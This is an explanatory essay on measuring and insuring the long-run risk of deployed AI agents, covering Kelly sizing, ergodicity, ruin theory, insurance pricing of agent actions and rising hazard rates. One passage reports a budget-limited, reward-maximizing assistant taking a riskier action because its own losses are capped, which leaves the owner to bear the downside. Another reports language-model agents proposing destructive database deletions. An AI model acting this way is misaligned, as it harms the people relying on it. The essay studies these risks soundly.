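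The Kelly criterion, named after John Kelly, who published it in 1956, is the rule of choosing the stake that gives the fastest long-run growth. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* describes the simplest case, in which a win doubles the stake and a loss forfeits it. If the chance of winning is p, the gambler should stake a share 2p − 1 of their money, which is 20% for a coin that wins 60% of the time. For other payouts, *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon’s Information Theory and Applications* divides the expected gain per dollar staked by the product of the possible gain and the possible loss per dollar. For a fair coin toss that gains 50% or loses 40% of the stake, the share is 0.05 / (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.25.

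The same formula can suggest what share of its assets a company should give an agent access to. Suppose an agent earns 2% a month on whatever it manages but has a 1% chance each month of destroying all of it. The expected gain is 0.98% a month, so a company that looked only at expected value would give the agent everything and almost certainly go bankrupt within a few decades. The Kelly share is 0.0098 / (0.02 × 1) = 49%. If the company gives the agent more than about 79%, the company's typical growth is negative.

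The recommended share is very sensitive to the failure rate. If the monthly chance of destruction is 2% instead of 1%, the expected gain is slightly negative and the Kelly share falls from 49% to zero. The company would need to know the rate to within a factor of two, but a short clean test is consistent with rates that differ by many orders of magnitude. Some assets also can't be usefully divided. A company can't give an agent 49% of a customer database, but it can reduce the share that a single mistake can destroy by keeping a backup that the agent has no permission to alter.

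The Kelly criterion isn't always cautious, either, because it rules out only a complete loss. With a one-in-a-million monthly chance of destruction, the company following it would put 99.995% of its assets within the agent's reach.

### What breaks ergodicity

The robot's destruction is an absorbing state, meaning that the agent can't get from there to any other state. According to Baumann and colleagues, such states break strong ergodicity. With two absorbing states, even asymptotic ergodicity can fail. For example, an operations agent might end up either permanently locked out of the servers, at no further cost, or permanently subscribed to a useless service that bills the company every month. The long-run loss then depends on which state the agent enters.

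The process may also contain several closed classes, which are sets of states that an agent never leaves once inside. Baumann and colleagues imagine that the delivery robot might work in either a small town or a big city. Suppose the direct route carries a 0.1% risk per trip in the town and 1.9% in the city, and half of the robots go to each. The average risk on the first trip is 1%, as before. But within 100 trips the chance of destruction is 10% in the town and 85% in the city, which averages to 47%. Compounding the 1% risk over 100 trips gives 63%, which is too high for the group as a whole and far too low for a robot in the city.

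Ergodicity also fails if the probabilities keep changing, because then there may be no long-run average for either calculation to approach. For example, the operations agent's servers get new software, and attackers change their methods. Even fixed surroundings can seem to change. Baumann and colleagues mention environments too complex for an agent to model, and groups of agents that keep adapting to one another.

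The coin toss belongs to a different group of cases, in which each reward depends on the rewards so far. Baumann and colleagues note that multiplicative growth is common in biology and chemistry. Something similar can happen with AI agents if a company gives an agent more authority after every successful month. The amount at risk then grows with the agent's success, so a failure after a long clean record can cause a larger loss than an early one.

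The same process can have some quantities that are ergodic and others that are not. Peters and Gell-Mann point out that wealth isn't ergodic even in a game where the player wins or loses a fixed number of dollars each round, because the spread of possible totals keeps widening. The change in wealth per round is ergodic in that game, while in the multiplicative game the change in the logarithm of wealth is ergodic. If an agent makes independent errors of similar size, its hourly loss may be ergodic, but its total loss never is.

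### The dispute over ergodicity economics

Economists usually explain why people refuse bets like the coin toss with a utility function, which describes how much a person values each level of wealth. If an extra dollar is worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, a bet with a positive expected gain can lower expected utility. Peters and Gell-Mann used the coin toss to propose doing without utility. They argue that an expected value is relevant to an individual only if it also describes what happens to that individual over time. They conclude that a rational person should maximize the growth of wealth over time, which means averaging changes in dollars when gains add and changes in the logarithm of wealth when they multiply. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, an earlier work in the same programme, acknowledges that the multiplicative rule is mathematically equivalent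 to the logarithmic utility that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century, though the justification differs. Peters restated the case against standard economics in a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, and the approach became known as ergodicity economics.

The economist Paul Samuelson had objected to the Kelly criterion decades earlier. In *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted as Samuelson, 2011), he concedes that someone who follows the rule for long enough will almost certainly end up richer than someone who doesn't. But it doesn't follow that everyone should adopt the rule, because people can weigh the unlikely outcomes differently without making a mathematical mistake. In the coin toss, a person whose utility is the square root of wealth should stake 50% in every round, however many rounds there are. This person typically ends up with the wealth they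 started with, but has a small chance of becoming very rich. A more cautious person, whose utility is −1 divided by wealth, should stake about 12%.

Samuelson also denied that repetition makes a risky bet safe. *Risk and Uncertainty* considers a person at the edge of subsistence who is offered a favourable bet 100 times. The chance of losing every time is less than one in a million, but someone who can't survive any loss might still reasonably refuse.

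The replies to Peters were harsher. Doctor, Wakker and Wang published their objections in *Nature Physics* in 2020, and the Tinbergen Institute's *Views of fellows Peter Wakker and Tong Wang on the ergodicity problem* (2020) summarizes their verdict that his work rests on elementary misunderstandings. Toda (2023) calls ergodicity economics pseudoscience and says Peters's 2019 article never defines the economic problem it addresses. Ford and Kay (2023), in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, regard ergodicity economics as traditional growth maximization with a new metaphysical justification. They argue that its criticisms of utility theory are based on a misunderstanding of how that theory works, and that any general account of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology.

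In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"* (2023), Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and nine colleagues, including Peters, answered that Ford and Kay had misread the theory as applying only where almost no uncertainty remains. They also cited laboratory experiments in which the theory makes different predictions from expected-utility theory. In one of these, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, people's choices fitted a roughly logarithmic utility when gains multiplied and a roughly linear one when gains added. Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, again tested people under different wealth dynamics and estimated a utility function for each. In *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay maintain that the 2023 reply left their criticism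 unanswered.

The experiments are evidence about how people choose, but they can't establish how anyone ought to choose. The economists have the better argument on that question. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a strict growth maximizer would accept a certain loss of 99% of their wealth to avoid any chance, however small, of losing all of it. Almost no real deployment of an AI agent would be acceptable by that standard if complete loss were possible at all. Expected-utility theory can account for both the coin toss and the robot, as long as the calculation covers the whole game or the robot's whole life.

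### Which runs to average, and which quantity

The chance of ruin by time T is itself an ensemble average, the share of runs, out of many that start the same way, that have ended in ruin by then. If a tester sent 1,000 robots on 100 direct trips each, about 634 would not come back, and the estimate would be accurate to within about 3 percentage points. This estimate doesn't require ergodicity. The robots can behave very differently from one another, as long as the sample consists of complete runs and resembles the runs the tester wants to predict.

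Averaging gives misleading results if the runs are too short. One-trip episodes would correctly show a 1% chance of destruction, and because every direct trip is equally dangerous, compounding that figure would give the right answer for 100 trips. Multiplying the 89.1 points by 100 would be a mistake, however. For an agent with carried-over state, short episodes may not even give the right figure to compound, as in the example of the cluttered notes. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, identify a related difficulty for agents that assess their own risk. An assessment that stops at a fixed time can't respond to anything that happens later, and one that covers an endless run would need unlimited memory.

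Testing complete runs doesn't help if the tester averages the wrong quantity. The mean wealth of $13,150 in the coin toss is correct for complete 100-round games, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how a typical game ends. Baumann and colleagues make the same criticism of average-reward reinforcement learning, which measures reward per step over an unlimited time but takes an expected value first, and so would stake everything. Several groups have tried to train agents on growth over time instead. *Beyond expected value* (Sheng and Baumann, 2025) adds an estimate based on the geometric mean to the usual objective, and this method learns a winning strategy in the coin toss. Such methods have so far worked only in simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft.

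One long run cannot replace many, because the copy that the company watches may not develop a flaw that some other copies do.

This means that testing takes longer. The 109-day schedule for ruling out a yearly risk above 1% with 1,000 copies depends on the hours being interchangeable. Without that assumption, the developer needs about 298 separate failure-free runs that each last a full year. Adding copies can't shorten those runs, although a simulation that runs faster than real time might.

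### Who bears the loss

Peters and Gell-Mann acknowledge that an expected value can be relevant to a member of a large group that shares its resources. In the coin toss, if two players toss separate coins and divide their combined wealth equally after every round, the typical loss shrinks from 5% to 0.2% per round. Three players typically gain 1.6%, and a large group approaches the expected gain of 5%. Kendiukhov (2024), in *Risk Aversion in Non-Ergodic Systems*, likewise notes that the geometric mean becomes less relevant as the number of simultaneous gambles grows.

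An operator that runs one agent for each of 1,000 customers is in a similar position. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance per year of destroying its customer's data, and the operator pays $100,000 in compensation each time. If the losses are independent, the operator should expect about ten a year, and in more than 95% of years it will have between 4 and 17. It can treat the payments as a business expense and cover them by charging each customer $1,000 a year.

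Each customer has only one database, so in any year it either keeps its data or loses it. At a constant yearly risk of 1%, it has a 26% chance of losing its data at least once in 30 years. Compensation can cover a week of lost orders, but it may not make up for the loss of a hospital's patient records. The risk may also differ between customers without affecting the operator's total. If 900 customers have a yearly risk of 0.1% and the other 100 have a risk of 9.1%, the operator still pays for ten losses a year on average, but about nine of them fall on the 100 high-risk customers.

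Pooling protects the operator only while the losses are independent. If all the players in the coin toss bet on the same coin, sharing their wealth doesn't help, and the group's wealth typically shrinks by 5% per round however many players there are. A faulty model update that reaches every copy has the same effect. If the operator's only risk were a 1% chance each year of such an update destroying all 1,000 databases, it would still lose ten databases a year on average, but it would pay nothing in most years and occasionally owe $100 million at once.

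## How likely is ruin when losses are uneven and cannot be undone?

An operator that compensates customers for its agents' mistakes can take in more than it pays out on average and still run out of money after a bad month. Insurers face the same problem. Their standard model, the Cramér–Lundberg model, gives the probability of ruin based on how often losses occur, how large they are, and how much money is available to cover them. It began with work that Filip Lundberg published in 1903 and Harald Cramér later developed.

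### The Cramér–Lundberg model

Suppose a company sets aside a reserve u for the operations agent's mistakes and adds to it at a steady rate of c a day. Incidents happen at random and independently of one another, λ of them a day on average. Each costs a random amount X with mean μ. After t days the reserve is

U(t) = u + ct − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N),

where N is the number of incidents so far. Ruin occurs when U(t) first falls below zero, and ψ(u) is the probability that this ever happens.

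| Part of the model | In an agent deployment | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve u | Error budget for the agent's mistakes | Money can't replace the only copy of a database |
| Income c | Regular additions to the budget | An unspent monthly budget may lapse instead of accumulating |
| Losses X | Incidents and their costs | Carried-over state can link incidents that the model treats as independent |
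| Ruin | The budget runs out and the agent stops | The company may add money, or stop the agent sooner |

The model also assumes that the agent behaves the same way however little is left in the reserve. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) shows that this assumption can fail for an agent that maximizes its reward and knows it must stop at zero. In the paper's example, an assistant has 10 points of a user's goodwill left and one more answer to give. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of gaining 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20, for an expected gain of 7. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of gaining 10 points and a 5% chance of losing 100, for an expected gain of 4.5. But the assistant can't lose more than the 10 points it has, so its own expected gains are 8 for the moderate answer and 9 for the very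 detailed one, and it chooses the very detailed answer. An agent close to the end of its budget might similarly take larger risks and leave its owner to bear the losses.

The expected loss per day is λμ. The safety loading θ is the proportion by which income exceeds the expected loss, so c = (1 + θ)λμ. *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (2019) notes that if θ is zero or negative, eventual ruin is certain however large the reserve. If θ is positive, the reserve grows on average and the company has some chance of never running out.

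Lundberg's inequality gives an upper limit on the probability of ruin:

ψ(u) ≤ e^(−Ru), where R is the positive solution of λ(E[e^(RX)] − 1) = cR.

Martin-Löf and Sköllermo (2011), in *Notes on risk theory*, derive this bound by following the quantity e^(R × net loss), where net loss is total losses minus total income so far. The quantity starts at 1, and the equation for R keeps its expected value at 1. At the moment of ruin the net loss exceeds u, so the quantity exceeds e^(Ru). The probability of ruin therefore can't be above e^(−Ru), because the expected value would then be more than 1.

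For exponentially distributed losses, where the chance that a loss exceeds x is e^(−x/μ), there is an exact formula, which *Confidence intervals of ruin probability under Lévy surplus* (2021) gives as

ψ(u) = (λμ/c) × e^(−(1/μ − λ/c)u).

### Two agents with the same failure rate and the same average loss

Two hypothetical versions of the operations agent each have a reserve of $20,000, an income of $1,200 a day, and one loss a day averaging $1,000. The safety loading is therefore 20% for both.

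The steady agent's losses are exponentially distributed with mean 1. The exact formula puts the company's chance of ruin at (1/1.2) × e^(−20/6), or 3.0%. Lundberg's inequality gives an upper limit of 3.6%.

The uneven agent has two kinds of incident. In 95% of them the loss has a mean of 0.5, and in the other 5% it has a mean of 10.5, with each kind exponentially distributed. The overall mean is still 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 10.5 = 1. For mixtures like this, Martin-Löf and Sköllermo show that the probability of ruin is a sum of exponential terms, one for each solution R of

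λ × [a₁/(b₁ − R) + a₂/(b₂ − R)] = c.

Here a₁ and a₂ are the shares of the two kinds of incident, and b₁ and b₂ are 1 divided by their mean losses. With a₁ = 0.95, b₁ = 2, a₂ = 0.05 and b₂ = 1/10.5, the equation reduces to

1.2R² − 1.5143R + 0.0381 = 0,

which has the roots 0.0257 and 1.236. A further formula gives the weight of each term, and the result is

ψ(u) = 0.736 × e^(−0.0257u) + 0.097 × e^(−1.236u).

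At u = 20 the second term is negligible and the first is 0.44, so the uneven agent has a 44% chance of ruining the company, about 15 times the steady agent's. A tester who reported only how often each agent failed and the average cost of a failure would give the same figures for both.

| Reserve | Chance of ruin, steady agent | Chance of ruin, uneven agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 83% |
| 20 | 3.0% | 44% |
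| 50 | 0.02% | 20% |
| 125 | under 1 in a billion | 3.0% |

With no reserve, the sizes of the losses affect the chance of ruin only through their mean. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo's derivation, which follows the net loss from one record high to the next, shows why their spread also matters once there is a reserve. At the start and after each record, the chance that the net loss ever sets a new record is λμ/c, or 83%, so both agents average five records. With no reserve, the first record ruins the company, whatever its size. But each record exceeds the last by an average of 1 for the steady agent and 5.75 for the uneven one, because rare large incidents account for 52.5% of the uneven agent's costs and the same share of its records. The highest net loss the company ever faces therefore averages 5 with the steady agent and almost 29 with the uneven one.

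The company could reduce the uneven agent's chance of ruin to 3% by increasing the reserve from 20 to 125, or by keeping the reserve at 20 and raising the income from 1.2 a day to about 4, four times the average loss.

### Heavy tails and clustered losses

Losses can be more uneven than these. Suppose 0.4% of an agent's incidents cost, on average, 68 times the overall mean, and so make up about 27% of the total cost. Someone who examined 100 incidents would have a 67% chance of seeing none of the expensive ones, and in that case would typically underestimate the average by about 27%. If the company set its income 20% above that estimate, it would still earn less than the true average loss, and ruin would be certain.

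In a mixture of exponentials, very large losses still become exponentially rare. When losses have heavy tails, they don't, and a single event can account for most of the total. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with weight and wealth. Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion people.

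For such losses, no positive R satisfies Lundberg's equation, and the bound isn't available. Ruin typically comes from one enormous loss instead of an accumulation of ordinary ones. For a large class of heavy-tailed losses, the probability of ruin from a large reserve is approximately

ψ(u) ≈ (1/θ) × (1/μ) × ∫ P(X > x) dx, integrated from u to infinity.

Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x is 1/(1 + x)², which again gives a mean of 1. With a 20% safety loading, the chance of ruin from a reserve of u is approximately 5/(1 + u). A reserve of 1,000 leaves about a 0.5% chance of ruin, and doubling it to 2,000 only halves that chance. For the steady agent, doubling the reserve from 20 to 40 reduces the chance of ruin from 3% to 0.1%. To keep the chance below 1%, the steady agent needs a reserve of about 27, while the heavy-tailed one needs more than 500.

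An agent's losses could plausibly be mostly small, with a tiny heavy-tailed share. *Efficient simulation of ruin probabilities when claims are mixtures* (2020) studies this case. Its method starts with a simpler model that leaves out the heavy-tailed losses, then adds corrections. A short test that happens to contain no catastrophe also leaves out those losses, but without the corrections.

Losses that come in clusters can be as dangerous as large ones. Suppose each loss is exponential with mean 1, as for the steady agent, but losses come in bursts, perhaps because a wrong entry in the agent's notes causes several mistakes before anyone removes it. If a burst starts every five days on average and the number of losses in it is geometrically distributed with mean five, the agent still averages one loss a day. The total loss from a burst is then exponential with mean 5, and the exact formula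 gives a 43% chance of ruin. This agent is almost as dangerous as the uneven one, even though none of its individual losses is unusually large. Tests that reset the agent after its first mistake would measure the size of single losses correctly but miss the bursts.

### Does every repeated risk end in ruin?

A reserve helps only with losses that money can cover. If an incident would destroy something irreplaceable, the chance of ruin depends on how the hazard rate of such incidents changes over time. Taleb and colleagues argue that anyone who takes a tiny risk of ruin, survives, and keeps taking it "will eventually go bust with probability 1". They conclude that any genuine risk of total ruin should count as inevitable.

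Ruin is certain if the hazard h is constant, because the chance of surviving n periods, (1 − h)^n, approaches zero as n grows. With a daily hazard of 1 in 10,000, the chance of survival is about 50% after 19 years and 1% after 126 years.

The conclusion doesn't hold if the hazard falls fast enough. Suppose it is 1/4 in the first period, 1/9 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. The chance of surviving the first three periods is

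3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 = 5/8.

Each factor 1 − 1/k² equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k². Nearly everything cancels when we multiply these factors, so the chance of surviving through the period with hazard 1/k² is (k + 1)/(2k). This approaches one half as k grows, so the process has a 50% chance of surviving forever even though every period carries some risk.

Even if the hazard keeps falling, the chance of surviving forever can be zero. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving through the period with hazard 1/k is 1/k, which approaches zero. When every hazard is below 1, the chance of surviving forever is positive if and only if the sum of the hazards is finite. The hazards 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, … meet this condition because they sum to about 0.645, while the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit.

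The steady agent is another exception. Its company faces some chance of ruin every day but has a 97% chance of never running out of money, because the reserve grows by 0.2 a day on average and becomes harder to exhaust. If the company capped the reserve at 20 and spent the surplus, the hazard would stop falling and ruin would be certain in the long run. An error budget that resets to the same amount every month has this problem. For irreversible losses, the hazard can fall only if the agent or its safeguards improve. Whether agents' hazards do fall is an empirical question.

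Taleb and colleagues intend their principle for systemic and irreversible harm, such as human extinction, and leave it to individuals whether to "bet the farm". They treat permanent harm as infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh any chance of it. I don't think this helps a company choose between agents, because it can't rank two options that both carry some risk of it. Their argument about evidence applies more directly. If an agent hasn't yet destroyed anything irreplaceable, its history contains no ruin to learn from, and learning from the first one would be too late to prevent the loss.

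For most deployments, the chance of ruin within a fixed period is more useful than the chance of eventual ruin. Constant daily hazards of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion both make ruin certain eventually, but over a year the first gives a 31% chance of ruin and the second less than 1 in 2 million. At a daily hazard of 1 in 10,000, the yearly chance is 3.6%, which is more than the steady agent's 3.0% lifetime risk of ruin from recoverable losses.

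For losses that a reserve can cover, most of the risk of ruin often falls within a finite period. Martin-Löf and Sköllermo give a formula for when ruin is likely to happen, if it does. For the steady agent, the formula gives about day 83, with a standard deviation of about 71 days. It is accurate only for large reserves, but it indicates that a company that gets through the first year has probably avoided ruin permanently, provided that the company lets the reserve grow and the agent doesn't change.

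### Pricing an agent's mistakes

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) applies insurers' methods to AI agents. It proposes trace-economic underwriting, which sets a price from the record of an agent's actions (its trace) and the customer's circumstances. The circumstances matter because the same database command might be harmless in a test environment and ruinous at a bank. The insurable unit is one monitored task for one customer, which the paper calls an episode, though it is real work with no reset afterward.

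The method has three steps:

- Fixed rules sort each action into a class such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment.
- Each action gets a score for how widely its effects could spread, how uncertain it is, when it occurs, and how clearly the agent would be responsible for any harm. The rules multiply this score by the action's irreversibility, which is 0 for reading a file, 0.2 for a database entry that can be rolled back, and 1 for a permanent deletion.
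- The scores are combined into a probability of loss, which the customer's assets and the terms of the contract turn into dollars.

In one example, an agent repairs code and then runs a migration on a production database. The migration raises the estimated probability of failure from 6% to 23%, because nearly all the agent's other actions only read files or run tests. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the premium is $12,324. Most of the difference is a charge for tail risk, equal to 0.3 times the average loss in the worst 5% of cases (CVaR).

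In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 episodes, the average pricing error fell from $17,700 with one flat price to $569. The test was favourable because the simulation generated each trace from the true probability of failure. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score predicted failed tasks only moderately well, at 0.637 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Expert auditors accepted 295 of 300 loss labels unchanged, but the dollar amounts behind those labels come from scenarios, because insurers don't yet have a claims history for AI agents.

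Accurate prices don't prevent losses. On 1,000 real coding traces, no pricing rule changed the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. That average fell by 72% when Xu and colleagues also required a review of any episode where a review was expected to save more than it cost, which was 18.8% of the episodes.

The method applies only to agents with a defined role, meaning a fixed kind of task and limited permissions. Xu and colleagues prove that reliable pricing needs more past episodes as the number of features describing a trace grows, and a defined role keeps that number finite. They exclude open-ended exploration and agents that create new goals during deployment. An operations agent that only answers alerts might qualify, but it might not if it also looks for its own work between alerts. They also say that combining risk across sessions would need a separate calibration, so the method doesn't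 yet price a long run in which one session's mistakes affect the next.

### Does a premium based on expected loss prevent ruin?

An insurer that charges exactly the expected loss has a safety loading of zero, so in the Cramér–Lundberg model its eventual ruin is certain. Adding a fixed percentage isn't reliable either, because an agent with steady losses and one with uneven losses would pay the same premium if their expected losses were equal.

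Xu and colleagues tested this in simulation, calling an insurer solvent if one period's premiums covered that period's claims and administrative costs. With a tail charge of 0.3 times CVaR, the insurer was solvent in 23.8% of simulated portfolios, compared with 1.7% under a rival formula. Raising the charge to 1.0 times CVaR increased solvency to 79.8% but cut the share of simulated deployments worth insuring from 78.7% to 51.5%. Requiring reviews raised that share to 67.5%.

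The comparison overstates the importance of the tail charge. In the database example, the rival formula sets a premium of only $3,732, less than the expected loss. When Xu and colleagues removed just the tail charge from their own formula, solvency again fell to a few percent. But a premium slightly above the true average should cover thousands of independent losses more often than not, so their estimates of the average were probably too low too. They acknowledge their estimate of the failure probability is biased.

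*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), a simulation of companies adopting AI, also bases the premium on more than the expected loss. Its insurer charges for a stress loss, expenses and the cost of capital, then applies a pricing multiplier of 2.95. The multiplier is an assumption of the simulation, so it isn't evidence of how much a real insurer would need to charge.

Premiums based on separate episodes do not account for a common shock, such as a faulty model update that causes losses for many customers at once. Xu and colleagues prove that if such a shock has probability q, and the insurer's assets per customer are less than the average loss it causes, the chance of ruin stays at or above q as the number of customers grows. They recommend limits on cover, reinsurance or a public backstop for these shocks.

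Limiting the payout per incident can greatly reduce the insurer's chance of ruin. Suppose the uneven agent's insurer pays at most 5 per incident and reduces its income to 0.81 a day, which keeps the safety loading at 20%. With the same reserve of 20, the chance of ruin is then at most 4.3% by Lundberg's inequality, compared with 44% without the limit. However, the customer now bears the part of each loss above 5, which is about a third of the total expected loss.

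### Charging for each action in advance

In *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen (2026) proposes to assign each action a toll before the agent takes it. The contract pairs every action that affects the outside world with a safer default, such as saving a draft instead of sending an email, or recording a proposed deletion instead of deleting a table. The toll is the risk of taking the action minus the risk of taking the default. A software gate allows the action only if a cautious estimate of the toll fits within the remaining budget, and then subtracts that estimate. Otherwise the agent must use the default or ask a person.

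If, with probability 1 − δ, no action's estimated toll is below its true toll, then the true tolls add up to no more than the initial budget with at least that probability. This follows because the gate never lets the sum of the estimates exceed the budget. The assumption about the estimates is harder to satisfy. Chen notes that a standard way of calibrating them generally fails when the agent's choices depend on them. The guarantee also doesn't cover harm that the safe defaults might cause.

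Over a long run, the assumption resembles the condition for surviving forever. In the companion paper *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026), each action has some chance of costing more than the gate reserved for it, and these chances must add up to no more than a fixed total. If that total is 5%, spread evenly over 10,000 actions, each action can have at most a 1 in 200,000 chance of an overrun. Confirming that rate directly, with 95% confidence, would take about 600,000 comparable actions without an overrun. In an endless run, the chance allowed per action would have to shrink toward zero, so the reserves would generally have to grow.

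Chen tested the gate by replaying 360 sequences of database actions proposed by three language models. Without the gate, the average loss ranged from $988 to $1,226 depending on the model. With a budget of 5,250 units there were no losses, because the gate blocked every action that counted against the budget. At 6,250 units the average loss was $227, and no destructive action got through. At 6,500 units, slightly more than deleting a table requires, 53% of the sequences included a destructive action and the average loss rose to $947.

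## Does an agent's failure rate rise or fall as it keeps running?

The chance of ruin over a long run depends on whether the agent's hazard rate rises or falls. It could rise as mistakes accumulate in the agent's notes and settings. But the failure rate across many deployments often falls over time even if no agent becomes safer, because the deployments most likely to fail do so early.

### How carried-over mistakes raise the hazard

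*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) models how lasting mistakes affect an agent's survival. The agent is clean, contaminated or failed. A contaminated agent has picked up an error that hasn't caused serious harm yet, such as a false entry in its notes. At each step, a clean agent becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated agent fails with probability 0.05, recovers with probability r, or stays contaminated. A failed agent stays failed. Wang and colleagues chose these probabilities for illustration and did not measure them.

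Suppose that the agent never recovers, so r = 0. It is still clean after N steps with probability 0.97^N. It is contaminated but hasn't failed with probability 1.5 × (0.97^N − 0.95^N), which comes from adding up all the steps at which the contamination could have begun. Together these give

chance of no failure in N steps = 2.5 × 0.97^N − 1.5 × 0.95^N.

A tester who runs five-step episodes, with a reset after each, would find a failure rate of 1.38%. Compounding that rate over 20 episodes, or 100 steps in total, predicts a 24% chance of failure. But the formula gives 89% for one continuous run of 100 steps.

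The prediction is too low because every episode starts with a clean agent, which needs at least two steps to fail. The hazard rate is zero at step 1, 0.5% at step 5, 1.6% at step 20 and 2.8% at step 100, and levels off at 3%. About 13% of the five-step episodes end with an agent that is contaminated but hasn't failed, nine times as many as end in failure. The tester counts these episodes as safe, and the reset removes the contamination. Longer episodes reduce the error, but testing with 20-step episodes would still give a predicted chance of failure of only 63% over 100 steps.

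| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Failure rate in five-step episodes | Predicted failure over 100 steps | Actual failure in a 100-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 24% | 89% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 23% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 1.1% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 0.9% | 16% | 23% |

The recovery rate, r, greatly affects the risk over a long run but barely changes the results of a short test. A thousand five-step episodes would contain about 14 failures if the agent never recovers and about 11 if r is 0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If r is 0.5, contamination lasts less than two steps on average, so the hazard stops rising almost immediately and the short test underestimates the long-run risk by much less.

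There is some evidence that agents' errors make later errors more likely. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting wrong answers into a language model's history made its later answers less accurate. They also cite records of GPT-4 editing code, where 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. The editing records are weaker evidence than the experiment because a difficult task can cause several failed edits in a row even if none of them causes the next. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no response fully removed the original error, but a sample of failures leaves out agents that recovered.

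### The Patriot missile and the Boeing 787

Conventional software can fail in the same way, without any randomness. In February 1991, a US Patriot missile battery in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, traces the failure to the battery's clock. The computer counted the time since it was switched on in tenths of a second, and lost some precision when converting this count for its tracking calculations. The error grew in proportion to the running time, from 0.0034 seconds after one hour to 0.34 seconds after 100 hours. A Scud flies at about five times the speed of sound, so a 0.34-second error shifted the computer's search area by 687 metres.

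The Patriot would lose a Scud after about 20 hours of continuous operation, and the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100. The system's designers had expected it to stay in one place for only a few hours. Eight-hour tests would never have shown a target lost to this fault, although they could have revealed the growing error. Two weeks before the Scud attack on Dhahran, the Army received Israeli data showing that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, it would reach the 50% shift at which the system loses its target after 20 hours.

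Army officials corrected the software but didn't work out how long a battery could safely run, because they assumed nobody would run one longer than that. They warned users about "very long run times" without giving a number. Restarting the computer would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

The Boeing 787 had a fault that took much longer to appear. According to a safety directive in the Federal Register (2015), a counter in each of the aircraft's generator control units overflows after 248 days of continuous power, which puts the unit into failsafe mode. If the four main units were switched on at the same time, they would all enter this mode together, so having four would not prevent the aircraft from losing all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

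Boeing found the problem in laboratory testing. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, told airlines to switch off the power at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. A 2018 FAA rule, *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes*, required new software instead.

Restarting the Patriot or the 787 returns it to its starting condition as far as these faults are concerned, because all the harmful carried-over state in each system is in one counter. Engineers could also calculate how long each system could safely run. An AI agent carries over notes, permissions and past changes to a company's servers, and these contain no single number like that counter. Clearing the agent's notes may remove useful knowledge along with the errors.

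### When deployments differ

Differences between deployments, by contrast, make the compounding formula overestimate the chance of failure, as it did for the delivery robots in the town and the city. Suppose half of the operations agent's deployments never fail and the other half have a 2% chance of failing in each hour, perhaps because the agent misreads a type of database that only some companies use. Within 100 hours, 43% of deployments will have at least one failure, compared with 63% if every deployment had the average risk of 1% per hour.

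If agents keep working after a failure, the expected number of failures is one per deployment, whether deployments differ or are all alike. But failures are more clustered when deployments differ. A deployment with at least one failure then has 2.3 on average, compared with 1.6 when all deployments are alike.

For any mixture of constant failure rates, compounding the average rate overstates the cumulative risk of failure. The chance of surviving n hours, (1 − p)^n, is a convex function of p, so its average across the mixture is higher than its value at the average p.

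Differences between deployments can also make the hazard appear to fall. In the mixed group, it is 1% in the first hour. After 100 hours, about 57% of the deployments have had no failures, and most of these are the ones that never fail. The average chance that a surviving deployment fails in the next hour is then 0.23%. This drop occurs because vulnerable deployments make up a smaller share of the survivors, even though no agent has become safer.

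This can hide the effect of contamination. Suppose half of all deployments never fail and the other half follow the three-state model with no recovery. Among deployments that haven't failed yet, the hazard rises to about 0.8% per step around step 30, then drops to 0.3% by step 100 and below 0.02% by step 200. Within each vulnerable deployment, however, the hazard keeps rising toward 3%. A developer that saw failures become rarer across all its customers might relax monitoring just when the remaining vulnerable agents were most likely to fail.

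### Does risk per second compound?

People who worry about advanced AI sometimes disagree over whether a small risk per second compounds when nobody knows if a system is safe at all. If each month carries an independent 5% risk of disaster, the risk over 60 months is 95%. But suppose the 5% reflects doubt about the system's design, with a 5% chance that it will cause a disaster in the first month and a 95% chance that it never will. The risk over 60 months is then still 5%, and a month without a disaster is strong evidence that the system is safe. If the monthly risk were known and independent, a safe month would be no evidence about the next one.

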